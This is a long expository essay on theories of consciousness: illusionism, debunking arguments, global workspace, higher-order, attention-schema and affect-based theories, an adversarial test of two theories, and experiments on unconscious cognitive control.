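Functionalists who define experience by its causal role have particular trouble explaining why it puzzles us. If "pain" simply meant a state with certain causes and effects, an account of those causes and effects should leave nobody puzzled. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in 1970 about David Armstrong's functionalism, which he thought left it mysterious why anyone had ever worried about other minds. So a functionalist like Lewis can deduce experience from function but has to explain why the definition seems to leave something out. An illusionist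 can say that our concept of experience is not functional and that nothing fits it.

Researchers know little about how common puzzlement about consciousness is. Chalmers cites a 2018 study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, who found that people consider phenomena tied to subjective experience relatively hard for science to explain. In a survey of professional philosophers, 36 per cent thought zombies conceivable but impossible, and 16 per cent thought them inconceivable.

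Armstrong suggested that our puzzlement about consciousness comes from what introspection fails to reveal. In a stage illusion, a cloth hides a woman's head, and the audience goes from not seeing her head to seeming to see that she has none. We might likewise go from not noticing that experience is a brain process to thinking we notice that it is not one. But we usually don't make this mistake. When a taller person blocks our view of someone's head, we don't see a headless body.

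Chalmers tests proposals like this by applying them to beliefs. Introspection reveals no more about the neural basis of believing that Paris is in France than about the neural basis of seeing red, but the belief does not seem nearly as mysterious. Something must explain this difference, and one proposal starts from colour vision. The visual system has no access to the physics of surfaces, so it keeps track of their similarities by assigning them simple qualities, which we could describe by their positions on red–green, blue–yellow and brightness scales. Introspection might treat sensory states the same way, so that they seem to have simple qualities unlike anything physical. Beliefs would not need such qualities, because we can tell them apart by what they are about.

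Chalmers finds this promising but incomplete. People readily accept that colours, as we see them, are not really in objects. They find it much harder to accept that the feeling of pain is not really in their minds. The philosopher François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has tried to explain this resistance. He thinks we have an innate theory of how perception works, and that this theory makes an illusion of experience seem impossible:

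1. To have an illusion of something is to be affected just as if we were perceiving it correctly, when it is not there.
2. So to have an illusion of pain would be to be affected just as if we were correctly aware of a pain, when there was no pain.
3. But anyone who is affected in that way is in pain.
4. So the pain would be both present and absent, which is impossible.

Kammerer does not endorse this reasoning, but he thinks our innate theory leads us to it and that it explains why illusionism sounds absurd. Chalmers replies that people are just as resistant to the claim that nobody has any experiences, which does not mention illusion. Kammerer's account therefore probably explains only part of the resistance.

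### A program that cannot describe its colours

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes an attempt to build some of these mechanisms. Buck Shlegeris wrote the program, which receives colours as numbers from 0 to 255, such as 20 for red and 21 for a very similar shade. The agent stores each number in memory, but it answers questions using a theorem prover, a component that works out what follows from a set of axioms. The prover receives only the sizes of the differences between the numbers, and no information about why it lacks the numbers themselves.

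Suppose the agent sees colours 20, 21 and 150, in that order. The theorem prover can use the differences, which are 1, 130 and 129, but not the three numbers. The agent then behaves as follows:

- If someone asks whether the first colour is more like the second or the third, it correctly chooses the second.
- If someone asks whether the first colour is 20, it says it doesn't know.
- It judges that the first colour has some definite value of its own, but it cannot say what the value is.
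- If it knows that other agents make the same comparisons, it judges that their colours might be the reverse of its own.

Another agent might store 235, 234 and 105 where the first stores 20, 21 and 150. The differences between the values would still be 1, 130 and 129, so both agents would give the same answers to every question about similarity.

The agent also concludes, by Kammerer's reasoning, that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences. Shlegeris wrote that reasoning into the program in logical form.

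The program shows that a simple system with limited access to its own states can conclude that they have qualities it cannot describe, and that these qualities might be inverted in others. Hardly anyone would say that this system has experiences. Chalmers takes this as a reason to be cautious about proposals to test machines for consciousness by checking whether they are puzzled about consciousness.

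But the agent's first two conclusions are true. Its colours have definite values, stored in its memory, and another agent's values could be reversed. Someone who thinks experiences have real qualities can therefore use the program as a model of how we come to have correct beliefs about them. The agent cannot describe its colours because its access to them is limited, but this does not make the colours an illusion.

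The program also never concludes that no physical account could explain the qualities it is unable to describe, and that conclusion matters most to the hard problem. We also can't learn much about people from the agent's certainty about its own experiences, because the programmer supplied the premises. We would need psychological evidence that people reason from the same ones.

Muehlhauser does not regard the agent as a compelling defence of illusionism. He had hoped that later versions could reproduce so many features of human consciousness that critics would struggle to name a missing one. He gave up the project partly because most of the work went into making the theorem prover usable, and partly because explaining even ten mechanisms would take more text than many people would read. The logic was also too rigid to represent some human attitudes, such as those of someone who assumes everyone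 sees colours alike until they hear about inverted spectra and change their mind.

### From explained to unjustified

Suppose scientists did explain the whole conviction without mentioning experience. Many people think that once we can explain belief in gods by psychological and social forces alone, we have less reason to believe in gods. Chalmers sets out a similar "debunking" argument about experience:

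1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The argument depends on what "independent" means. Neuroscientists could explain my belief that there is a table here by describing events in my brain, without mentioning a table, and the same events could occur in a hallucination. My belief is still justified, because a table did cause it. So an explanation of a belief can omit the thing we believe in, and could have been true without that thing, without undermining the belief. The second premise is plausible only if experience neither causes nor constitutes any part of the process that leads to the belief.

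A solution to the meta-problem would not establish that experience does not exist. If pain is C-fibre firing and C-fibre firing makes people believe they are in pain, then pain causes the belief, even if scientists describe it in other terms. The same is true if pain is a functional state that helps to produce the belief. Some Russellian monists can also resist the debunking argument, because they hold that experience underlies physical processes. Epiphenomenalists cannot reply in this way and have to rely on acquaintance. The debunking argument is therefore strong against epiphenomenalism but much weaker against the view that experience exists.

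Chalmers adds that we posit gods partly to explain other things, such as the order in nature, so we can drop them if something else explains those things. But he thinks experience is itself one of the things we have to explain. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify this confidence once we have explained away all our intuitions about experience. He thinks any justification would require extravagant metaphysics, such as a non-physical self. But explaining why we have an intuition does not by itself discredit it, as the table shows.

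Another worry is that our beliefs about consciousness may be true only by coincidence. Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that on Chalmers's theory a purely mechanical process writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers "just happen to be perfectly right". Even if experience causes our beliefs about it, something else could apparently have caused the same beliefs, so we seem lucky that experience does.

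Chalmers admits that this is uncomfortable. One way to remove the luck is to say that only experience could play the relevant causal role. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed that experiences are by their nature powers to produce certain effects, and on a strong version of her view nothing else could have those powers. But if only experience could fill some role in a person's functional organisation, then any functional duplicate of that person must also have experience. This answer would concede that function metaphysically necessitates experience, though it would not follow that anyone could deduce experience from function.

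The same worry applies to theories that tie experience to living cells or physical wiring, since a duplicate without either would still say everything we say about consciousness. Their supporters can reuse Block's reply about mousetraps, but Chalmers finds it far from obvious that integrated information causes our reports.

Debunking also raises a difficulty for illusionists. Tartaglia argues in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that if physicalism is true, experience must be an illusion, but that this would undermine the evidence for our physical picture of the world. Illusionists can reply that science requires only reliable perception, which they can describe functionally. This is a good reply if evidence is information that guides belief, but not if evidence must be something we experience.

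### Can anything seem without experience?

The most common objection to illusionism is that illusions are themselves experiences. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if I seem to be in pain, I am in pain. John Searle wrote that where consciousness is concerned, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Illusionists answer that something can "seem" to be so in a purely functional sense. On this view, "it seems to me that I am in pain" means that introspection represents me as being in pain, and that this makes me judge, say and do certain things. Chalmers accepts that this is coherent. He mentions the common impression that we see the whole visual field in detail, when in fact we see little detail away from the centre. Someone with this impression misjudges their experience, but they need not also have an experience of detail. Illusionists extend this account to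 all supposed experiences.

In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) tries to turn the objection against people who believe in experience. He imagines a chamber that makes its occupants wrong about their own experiences. On one setting, they have an agonising experience for ten minutes but are aware of it, and remember it, as intensely pleasurable. On the other, the reverse happens. Shabasson expects people to choose the first setting, and infers that only the awareness matters to them and that the supposed experience behind it does nothing.

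But people would presumably choose that setting because they expect the ten minutes to feel pleasant. If so, being aware of pleasure is itself an experience, and the example still includes one. Shabasson argues separately against the view that awareness alone makes up experience. The chamber is better evidence against a sharp division between an experience and our awareness of it than against the existence of experience.

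Chalmers thinks illusionism is coherent but false, because people sometimes feel pain and illusionism implies that nobody does. Frankish could reply that people feel pain in a functional sense, but Chalmers answers that this is not the sense in which they obviously feel pain. Illusionists also predict that we will find the existence of pain obvious, but Chalmers says his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that people who reason this way cannot show that their crucial premise has the support it needs.

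Chalmers's zombie twin would make the same argument just as confidently, so the argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts that introspection gives us more than conviction. Someone who is acquainted with pain may still be right to rely on the argument. Frankish, in *Not Disillusioned*, grants that the intuition is powerful but recommends distrusting it for now, while researchers see how far an illusionist explanation can go.

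## Theories that tie experience to executive control

Several scientific theories place experience in the mechanisms a brain uses to decide what to do. Unlike Schacter's model, in which a separate component for experience passed its results to an executive system, these theories have no such component. They hold that experience consists of information reaching the systems that decide and act, or of a system keeping track of its own states, its attention or its needs. Each theory combines a testable mechanism with the further claim that this mechanism amounts to experience.

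### Broadcasting to the whole brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later worked out how a brain might implement it. Block, in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, describes a mechanism that runs roughly as follows:

1. Many groups of neurons process information at the same time, without any experience.
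2. Groups that represent different things compete with one another.
3. A winning group sets off reverberating activity in the front of the brain, through long-range connections.
4. This activity keeps the winner going and broadcasts its content to the systems for reasoning, memory, report and decision.
5. The content stays available until another group wins.

A guest at a party might hear a dozen conversations without being able to repeat any of them. If somebody says the guest's name, that sound draws the guest's attention away from the others, and the guest can turn round, answer, and remember it later.

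Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote that this wide availability of information is what we experience as a conscious state. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) urged readers to take the "is" literally, meaning that the broadcasting is itself the consciousness. He thought many people who accepted the mechanism still pictured broadcasting as causing something further, such as an inner glow.

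Dennett compared consciousness to fame. Suppose a novelist is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show, but an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up everyone's attention for a month. The novelist has everything that normally leads to fame but does not become famous, because fame consists in its usual effects. Dennett thought a content in the brain is likewise conscious only if it has the usual effects on memory, speech and action. He also thought the brain needs no inner executive to receive the broadcast. On his view, contents that win one competition influence the next, and the executive is a temporary coalition of these winners.

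Dennett proposes that experience and broadcasting are identical, rather than deducing one from the other, and argues that nothing about experience is left over once broadcasting is accounted for. He compares people who believe there is something more to naive Americans who accept that francs and yen are worth only what they can be exchanged for, but think dollars also have a real value. Economists can ignore that belief once they have explained why people hold it. However, the comparison holds only if we believe in experience for equally poor reasons, and Dennett's critics think they know about pain by feeling it.

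Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, replied that broadcasting explains how a content becomes available for thought, report and action, which is access consciousness, and that this is a separate question from how the content comes to be experienced. We call reddened skin "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, though something else could produce exactly the same change. People might likewise call a state "conscious" only if it was widely available, even if a state that felt the same could occur when damage had blocked its route to the workspace.

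Block also asks how anyone could know that the broadcasting makes a state conscious, and not the biology that carries it out in humans.

Block illustrates the difference between experience and access with a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Sperling flashed grids of letters, such as three rows of three, for about a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or most of the letters, but they could name only about half. If a tone immediately afterwards signalled which row to report, they could usually name every letter in it, whichever row it was. Block thinks they experienced all the letters but had access to only some.

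Dehaene and Naccache think people experienced only the letters that reached the workspace. Block compares people, on this account, to someone who believes a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they look. He objects that people report seeing an array of letters, not an array of blobs that turn into letters when they attend to them. He is right about how it seems to them, but the only direct evidence that they experienced more than they could name is their own report. They can report that general impression only because it reached the workspace, so the experiment fits both accounts.

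### Thoughts about one's own states

Higher-order theories start from the idea that a conscious state is one a person is aware of being in. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the visual system can represent red without any experience of red. The representation becomes conscious when the person also has the thought that they are seeing red. That thought is usually unconscious itself. Monitoring one's own states in this way differs from controlling one's actions, but it probably depends on the frontal cortex, as the workspace does.

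Block distinguishes an ambitious form of this theory from a modest one. Modest theorists say only that one sense of "conscious" is "accompanied by a higher-order thought", which leaves experience unexplained. Ambitious theorists say that having such a thought is what makes a state an experience.

The ambitious form needs several qualifications. A person might notice that they are slamming doors and infer that they are angry, but this would not make the anger conscious, so Rosenthal excludes thoughts that people reach by conscious inference or observation. Someone might also learn through biofeedback to sense the state of their liver directly. Nobody would conclude that the liver was conscious, so Rosenthal adds that only mental states can become conscious in this way. Block considers these additions arbitrary in a theory of what experience is, and they seem to assume that we already know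 which states are experiences.

A harder problem arises if the thought and the state do not match. Suppose someone thinks they have a throbbing pain in the toe, but their brain contains no representation of damage to the toe, only a visual representation of red. If the visual representation determines what the experience is like, the thought seems irrelevant. If the thought determines it, there is no difference between having an experience and merely thinking that one has it. Rosenthal accepts that the thought is enough for the experience, even when there is no sensory state for it to be about.

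Infants are also a problem for these theories. Babies circumcised without pain relief show more distress at a vaccination up to six months later, which suggests that the operation hurt. But the density of connections in the frontal cortex peaks at about 15 months, compared with about three months in the auditory cortex. In one experiment, young children who had found out what was in a tube by looking or reaching inside answered almost randomly when asked how they knew. Block grants that this evidence is far from overwhelming, since even 13-month-olds show some ability to track what others believe, but it supports his more limited point that we have better reason to think infants feel pain than to think they have thoughts about their pain.

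Block mainly objects that neither higher-order nor workspace theorists can acknowledge the explanatory gap. He imagines a theory on which thoughts about thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of levels is prime. We could ask why prime numbers should matter, but that puzzle would exist only because of the theory. He says the same about the question of why thinking about a state, or broadcasting it, should make it conscious. For Block, the real gap is between an experience and its basis in the brain, whatever that basis is.

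This objection proves less than Block suggests. He prefers the view that experience is a biological state of the brain, but that state also has parts, such as single neurons, that are not conscious by themselves. He reconciles the explanatory gap with physicalism by saying that it lies between two concepts of the same state. Higher-order and workspace theorists can say this too, as long as they treat the identity they propose as a discovery and do not claim to have deduced it.

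### A model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory starts from a link between awareness and control. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) illustrates this link with a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues. Participants had to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. The dots disrupted the task most when 5 per cent of them moved together, too few for participants to see the direction. When 20 per cent moved together, participants could see the direction and the dots no longer disrupted the task. When the experimenters made the dots fainter, more of them had to move together before participants could see the direction, and the percentage that caused the most disruption rose too.

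People could apparently suppress the distraction only when it was strong enough for them to see. Graziano explains this kind of result as follows:

1. Attention changes constantly, and a system can control a changing process better if it has a model of that process.
2. The brain therefore builds a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema.
3. The model leaves out neurons and signals. It represents the person as simply being aware of something.
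4. When people say that they are aware of an apple, they are drawing on this model.
5. Because the model omits the machinery, awareness seems to them private and non-physical.

Researchers can test the early steps by building them. Thorat and Chopra cite a 2024 computer model in which a representation of attention emerged when tracking attention helped control it. The experiment with the dots is weaker support, because a stronger signal might independently cause both awareness of the motion and the suppression.

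The later steps explain what people say and believe about awareness. They do not entail that anyone has experiences, since Chalmers's zombie twin would have the same schema and say the same things. An illusionist can accept this. Anyone who thinks experience is real has to add that experience consists in having the schema, and the schema's usefulness for controlling attention is no evidence for that.

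Chalmers and Kammerer doubt that the theory explains even why consciousness puzzles us. A simplified model would give us an incomplete picture of awareness, but that picture need not seem incompatible with physics. People's sense of where their arms are also leaves out the muscle fibres, but nobody concludes that arms are non-physical.

### Feeling as a way of ranking needs

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks that theorists have concentrated on the wrong functions. Vision and memory can work without experience, so an account of either will seem to leave experience out. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue that feeling is different, and that explaining one affective function would automatically explain experience. They are replying to Chalmers, who had said that this is true of no cognitive function.

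On their account, reflexes usually keep an animal's body within safe limits without any feeling. But an animal in a burning building can't restore its oxygen by breathing as usual. It has to try something new, and feeling lets it know whether things are getting better or worse before it is too late. Feeling also ranks needs according to the opportunities at hand. For example, a lecturer's bladder may fill throughout a long lecture, but the lecturer usually feels it only at the end, when relief is possible.

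Solms and colleagues are developing an artificial agent on these principles. It lives in a simple virtual world and has to meet three competing needs to "survive". The agent cannot read the true state of its simulated body or surroundings. At each step, it uses a few observations to estimate how pressing each need is and how likely each course of action is to satisfy it. It then prioritizes one need, acts, and adjusts its confidence based on what happens.

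Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass a test for feeling in animals. Zebrafish pass it by returning to places where they have received drugs with no nutritional value, and many researchers think they do this because they like the feeling. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and artificial consciousness chose this test as the most compelling one. Solms and colleagues expect that if signals that used to accompany a resource appeared where there was none, the agent would keep going back because it would wrongly infer that it could satisfy a need there.

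They do not regard passing as proof. As they point out, a zombie with a faulty sensor that registered cocaine as food would pass too. Their case depends on the mechanism, and they argue for it in roughly this way:

1. Running out of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe, so its badness is subjective.
2. Needs differ in kind. If an animal that scored 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation added these up to 16 out of 20, it might bring the total down by cooling off, and then suffocate. So its needs are qualitatively distinct.
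3. An animal cannot deal with every need at once, so some become salient and others do not.
4. A feeling just is a subjective, qualitatively distinct and selectively salient state that is good or bad for the organism.
5. So there is something it is like to be a system with such states.

The first three steps are plausible, but they use "subjective" and "qualitatively distinct" in a thin sense, as Solms and colleagues say. A robotic rover might have to keep its battery charged and its electronics warm. A flat battery would be bad for the rover and for nothing else nearby, no amount of warmth would make up for it, and the software would have to rank the two problems by urgency. Even then, we could still ask whether the rover felt anything. So the fourth step does not follow from the first three. It is either a definition, in which case "feeling" no longer means something an animal experiences,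 or a claim that experience is identical to this kind of ranking.

Solms and colleagues add that the agent has a point of view, because its estimates can differ from the facts, and they call its uncertainty "felt". But a car's computer can also be wrong about how much fuel is left, and could attach a margin of error to its estimate. They also say that a zombie without felt uncertainty would notice that the "cocaine" did not nourish it and stop going back. But that zombie has better information than the agent, so it is not a functional duplicate. A zombie that was a functional duplicate would have the same information and the same estimates of uncertainty, and would return just as often. The comparison therefore shows how uncertainty affects the agent's behavior, but not that the agent feels it.

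Solms and colleagues have a better argument about which feelings go with which functions. Inverting the colours people experience might leave their behaviour unchanged, but swapping pleasure for pain would surely lead to disastrous choices. Like Farkas's argument that the feeling of pain suits its role, this one starts from states that already have a feeling. Solms and colleagues concede in a note that it shows only how an affect must feel if it is conscious. They also say that they aim only to provide a clue, and that their case for the agent does not depend on their views about the hard problem. The clue may be a good one, because valence limits what an experience could be like more tightly than colour does. But they have not shown that explaining this function automatically explains experience.

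### Testing two theories against each other

Supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory, which ties experience to how a system's physical parts constrain one another, have tried to settle part of their dispute by experiment. They worked with neutral researchers to agree on a design and on what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

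The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, from the front or the side, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to watch for two targets. The main analyses focused on pictures irrelevant to the task, to separate seeing a picture from acting on it.

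The theories made different predictions about where and when the brain would carry information about a picture:

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The back of the brain carries it, and prefrontal signals add nothing | Both areas carried the category. Orientation was clear at the back but mostly absent from prefrontal cortex |
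| What happens while the picture stays on? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | No prefrontal electrode showed the predicted pair of bursts. Some activity at the back did last, but information about orientation did not |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and category-specific areas, briefly | Early and later visual areas, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither prediction |

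The missing second burst is the workspace theory's most serious failure. When a blank screen replaced a picture, people's experience plainly changed, so the workspace should have updated. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it in 10 electrodes in visual areas. Prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which particular face or object people were seeing.

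Integrated information theory failed most clearly on synchronisation. The theory requires sustained synchrony at higher frequencies, but the researchers found only brief synchrony at low frequencies. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, which makes this failure less certain. Using a further measure that was not part of the agreed test, the researchers found brief links between prefrontal and category-specific areas, as workspace theorists had expected.

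Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

These results are evidence against particular claims about the human brain. They do not show whether function is enough for experience, and results that clearly favored the workspace theory would not have shown this either. Ferrante and colleagues had no direct way to test broadcasting or integrated information, so they tested where in the brain the mechanisms are supposed to be. A workspace theorist could keep the idea of broadcasting and locate the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex.

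The study also tested whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary for experience. If people see a picture disappear and no second prefrontal burst occurs, the burst is not necessary for that experience. A mechanism can be sufficient without being necessary, but to test sufficiency, researchers would need a system that had the mechanism and an independent way to find out whether the system had experiences. They could not rely on what the system told them, because a functional duplicate without experience would say the same things as a person.

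### From correlation to identity

Carruthers has argued that if later experiments found that people experience something exactly when their brains broadcast it, we could conclude that experience is broadcasting. His reason is that this would also explain why experience puzzles us. The workspace makes its contents available to the systems we use to think about our own states, and these systems can form the isolated phenomenal concepts that make zombies conceivable.

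This explains why people are puzzled by experience, but it does not show that experience must be the broadcasting itself. Someone who thinks experience is a biological process can agree that we become puzzled about it only when its contents reach the workspace.

Carruthers concludes from his view that there is no fact about whether most animals are conscious. Animals have something like a human workspace, but it lacks some of the systems that receive broadcasts in humans, and he thinks nothing determines how similar a workspace must be to ours for its owner to be conscious. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, objects that people's minds differ too, so by the same reasoning there might be no fact about whether a young child, or anyone whose mind works differently from one's own, is conscious.

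Black thinks scientists can accept an identity they cannot deduce if it best explains the evidence. But even a perfect correlation between broadcasting and experience would not settle Block's question of whether experience is the broadcasting or the biology that carries it out. To help choose between such candidates, Black argues that introspection reveals some of the functional structure of experience. Someone who sees a half-eaten apple on a desk experiences its colour, shape and smell as belonging to one object in a certain position relative to their own body. Black infers that a conscious system must combine such information and make it available for decisions.

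If Black is right, we can reason from experience to the functions it requires, which would rule out some theories and help decide which features of a workspace matter. But Black says explicitly that these conditions are necessary and not sufficient, so a system could meet all of them and it would still be an open question whether it had any experience.

### What a complete functionalist theory would owe

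Thorat and Chopra take functionalism as a working hypothesis and ask what it would take to turn it into a theory. They object to theories that identify consciousness with one useful operation and leave the rest as a philosophical footnote. A "full-stack" theory, as they call it, would have to cover everything from the processes in a system to the experiences and what people say about them. It would need to explain:

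- which functional organisation constitutes experience, which processes carry it out, and why a system would have it
- why experiences resemble one another as they do, so that red looks more like orange than like blue
- why objects seem to be simply there in front of us, and not like images that we consult
- how being in pain differs from merely detecting damage and responding to it
- why people judge that they are conscious, and why they find consciousness so hard to explain

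To find out what awareness contributes, Thorat and Chopra looked for experiments in which people used the same information differently depending on whether they were aware of it. This is difficult because people are usually unaware of something when the signal is weak, and the weak signal alone may explain the difference. They found the best evidence for a link between awareness and attentional control, and some evidence, mostly from a single patient, for a link between awareness and judging one's own accuracy. One experiment with masked stimuli suggests that the brain can combine a line's orientation with its location without awareness. They stress that such links do not show that attentional control constitutes consciousness, or even that awareness improves attentional control.

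Evidence for one part of a theory does not automatically support the rest. Graziano may be right that a model of attention helps to control attention, but that is no reason to think the same model explains why pain hurts. Solms and colleagues say more about pain, but they admit that it is not obvious how colours and sounds would develop from feelings. Workspace theorists can explain how a person comes to report seeing red, but they have not explained why broadcasting that content is experienced as seeing red rather than green.

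A theory that met all these demands would be good evidence that experience is a kind of functional organisation, since no rival would explain as much. But it would let us deduce experience from function only if, without assuming that a system feels pain, we could work out that damage hurts from a description of how the system detects damage, avoids it and learns from it.

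## Executive control without experience

If experience is some form of executive control, nobody should have that form of control without experience. Blindsight seems like a good test of this. Some patients with the condition can reliably guess whether a grid in the blind part of their visual field was horizontal or vertical, and can shape a hand correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see.

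The guesses blindsight patients make about things in their blind field are not a good example of executive control. Block cites the psychologist Anthony Marcel's remark that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, though Block grants that the remark takes some poetic licence, since these patients probably can't make out shapes well enough to pick out a glass. The best guessers also seem to be the most passive patients. Block speculates that in a relaxed patient the executive system does not try out a strategy, so more specialised systems can determine the answer. Something similar may happen in alexia, where patients can no longer read a word at a glance and have to work it out letter by letter. In one study they guessed words better after seeing them for a quarter of a second than for two seconds, perhaps because the longer exposure gave the executive system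 time to start working through the letters.

Several writers have nevertheless drawn a conclusion about experience from blindsight:

1. Patients are not conscious of what is in the blind field.
2. They cannot use information about it in reasoning, or to guide action rationally.
3. So consciousness enables people to use information in these ways.

Block thinks this argument confuses two kinds of consciousness. If "conscious" means access-conscious, the first premise is much the same as the second, and the conclusion is trivial. If it means that the patient has an experience, the conclusion is interesting but doesn't follow. The patients lack both the experience and the access, but the damage might have removed both, so the case cannot show that one is missing because the other is.

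He finds the same mistake in an argument from epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who had a seizure while driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, supposedly without consciousness. Their behaviour also lacked flexibility and creativity, so John Searle inferred that consciousness promotes both. If these patients really experienced nothing, their behaviour comes closer to action without experience than blindsight does. But they only continued a routine, which takes little executive control.

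A better test case would be someone who could still use information to control their actions but had no experience of that information. Psychologists have looked for small-scale versions of this in healthy people.

### Unseen cues and stop signals

Lau and Passingham (2007), in *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex*, asked volunteers to judge either the sound or the meaning of a word. *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task* describes the two questions as whether the word had two syllables and whether it was concrete. A square or a diamond, shown just before the word, indicated which question to answer. A smaller square or diamond appeared before this cue, and on some trials it indicated the other task.

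The larger shape hid the smaller one through masking. In *What You Set Is Not What You See*, Leonard and Chiu report that the smaller shape was harder to see when it came 83 milliseconds before the instruction than 16 milliseconds before. They scanned 12 people but discarded the data from two who saw the shape better when it was supposed to be hidden.

With the longer gap, the others could only guess which small shape had appeared. Even so, they were slower and less accurate when it stood for the wrong task. Activity fell in brain areas for the assigned task and rose in areas for the other one, so Lau and Passingham concluded that the volunteers had started on the wrong task and were not merely distracted. Part of the prefrontal cortex associated with control was also involved.

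The hidden shape interfered more than the visible one. This is some evidence that the effect did not come from occasional glimpses of the hidden shape, because if it had, the visible shape should have interfered more. But the hidden shape had about five times as long to act before the instruction appeared, which might explain the difference. Leonard and Chiu add that the prefrontal activity could reflect a conflict between the two shapes rather than preparation for a task. They suggest adding a shape that stands for neither task.

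The small shape might also have made the instruction harder to recognise. *Consciousness and cognitive control* describes experiments by Mattler that make this less likely. In one task, a cue told people whether to judge a tone's pitch or timbre. Hidden cues still had an effect when he used several cues that did not look alike.

*Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (van Gaal et al., 2010) followed up the same group's earlier experiment on inhibition. In that experiment, 15 people pressed a button as fast as they could when a black ring appeared, unless a grey disc came first. If the disc came 83 milliseconds before the ring, people saw it and usually stopped. If it came only 17 milliseconds before, the ring hid it, and people asked whether a disc had appeared were right 51 per cent of the time. Participants still held back slightly more often than when there was no disc.

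For a second group in that experiment, the disc had nothing to do with stopping, and it made them press faster, as hidden shapes before a target often do. The researchers could not detect this speeding-up in the group that had learned to stop for the disc, and only that group showed a distinctive electrical response over the front of the brain. So the effect depended on what the disc meant, not just on its presence.

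In 2010 the team repeated the task in a scanner. Hidden stop signals could activate two areas involved in inhibition, the inferior frontal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area. When these areas were activated, people slowed down substantially, as if they had tried to stop and just failed. People slowed more when the areas were more active.

### How do researchers know that nobody saw it?

The simplest way to find out whether people saw a stimulus is to ask them, ideally after every trial. But people have different standards for what counts as seeing. Someone with a faint impression of a disc may say they saw nothing, and the researchers would then mistake a conscious influence for an unconscious one.

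Researchers can instead make people choose between alternatives, such as "disc" and "no disc", and check whether they do better than chance. They often measure this with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). If someone says "yes" on a proportion H of the trials where "yes" is right, and on a proportion F of those where it is wrong, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone guessing says "yes" equally often in both cases, so their d′ is 0 even if they are very reluctant to say "yes". If H is 53 per cent and F is 47 per cent, d′ is about 0.15.

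Counting every correct guess as a sign of awareness solves the problem of different standards, but it implies that blindsight patients see, since they can guess correctly about things they do not experience. Partly for this reason, Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, preferred to ask people what they saw. They acknowledge that relying on such reports may exaggerate how much people can do unconsciously.

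The two methods give different results because asking people what they saw assumes that they can report what they experience, while testing their guesses assumes that they cannot use information they do not experience. Nobody can check either assumption without another way of finding out what people experience. The evidence that something can influence people without their experiencing it is strongest when they both deny seeing it and cannot guess what it was.

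### Failed replications and limits

François Ric and Dominique Muller reported a much more impressive result in 2012. They showed people a hidden instruction, such as "add", followed by two hidden digits, such as 2 and 3. People responded faster to a visible 5, but only if the instruction had been to add. To do this, they would have had to read and remember the hidden instruction and apply it to the hidden digits. The result was also surprising because 1.2 seconds passed between the digits and the visible number, and according to *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation*, hidden stimuli generally stop affecting behaviour after about half a second.

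Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, could not reproduce the earlier finding of unconscious addition. They also found problems with the original test of awareness. People had to pick out the pair of digits from all 25 possible pairs, so someone who had clearly seen one digit could easily fail. The test also did not measure awareness of the instruction. Tal and Mudrik used more sensitive tests and three times as many trials. They found no sign of unconscious addition in their first experiment, with 126 people, or in a second that was closer to the original.

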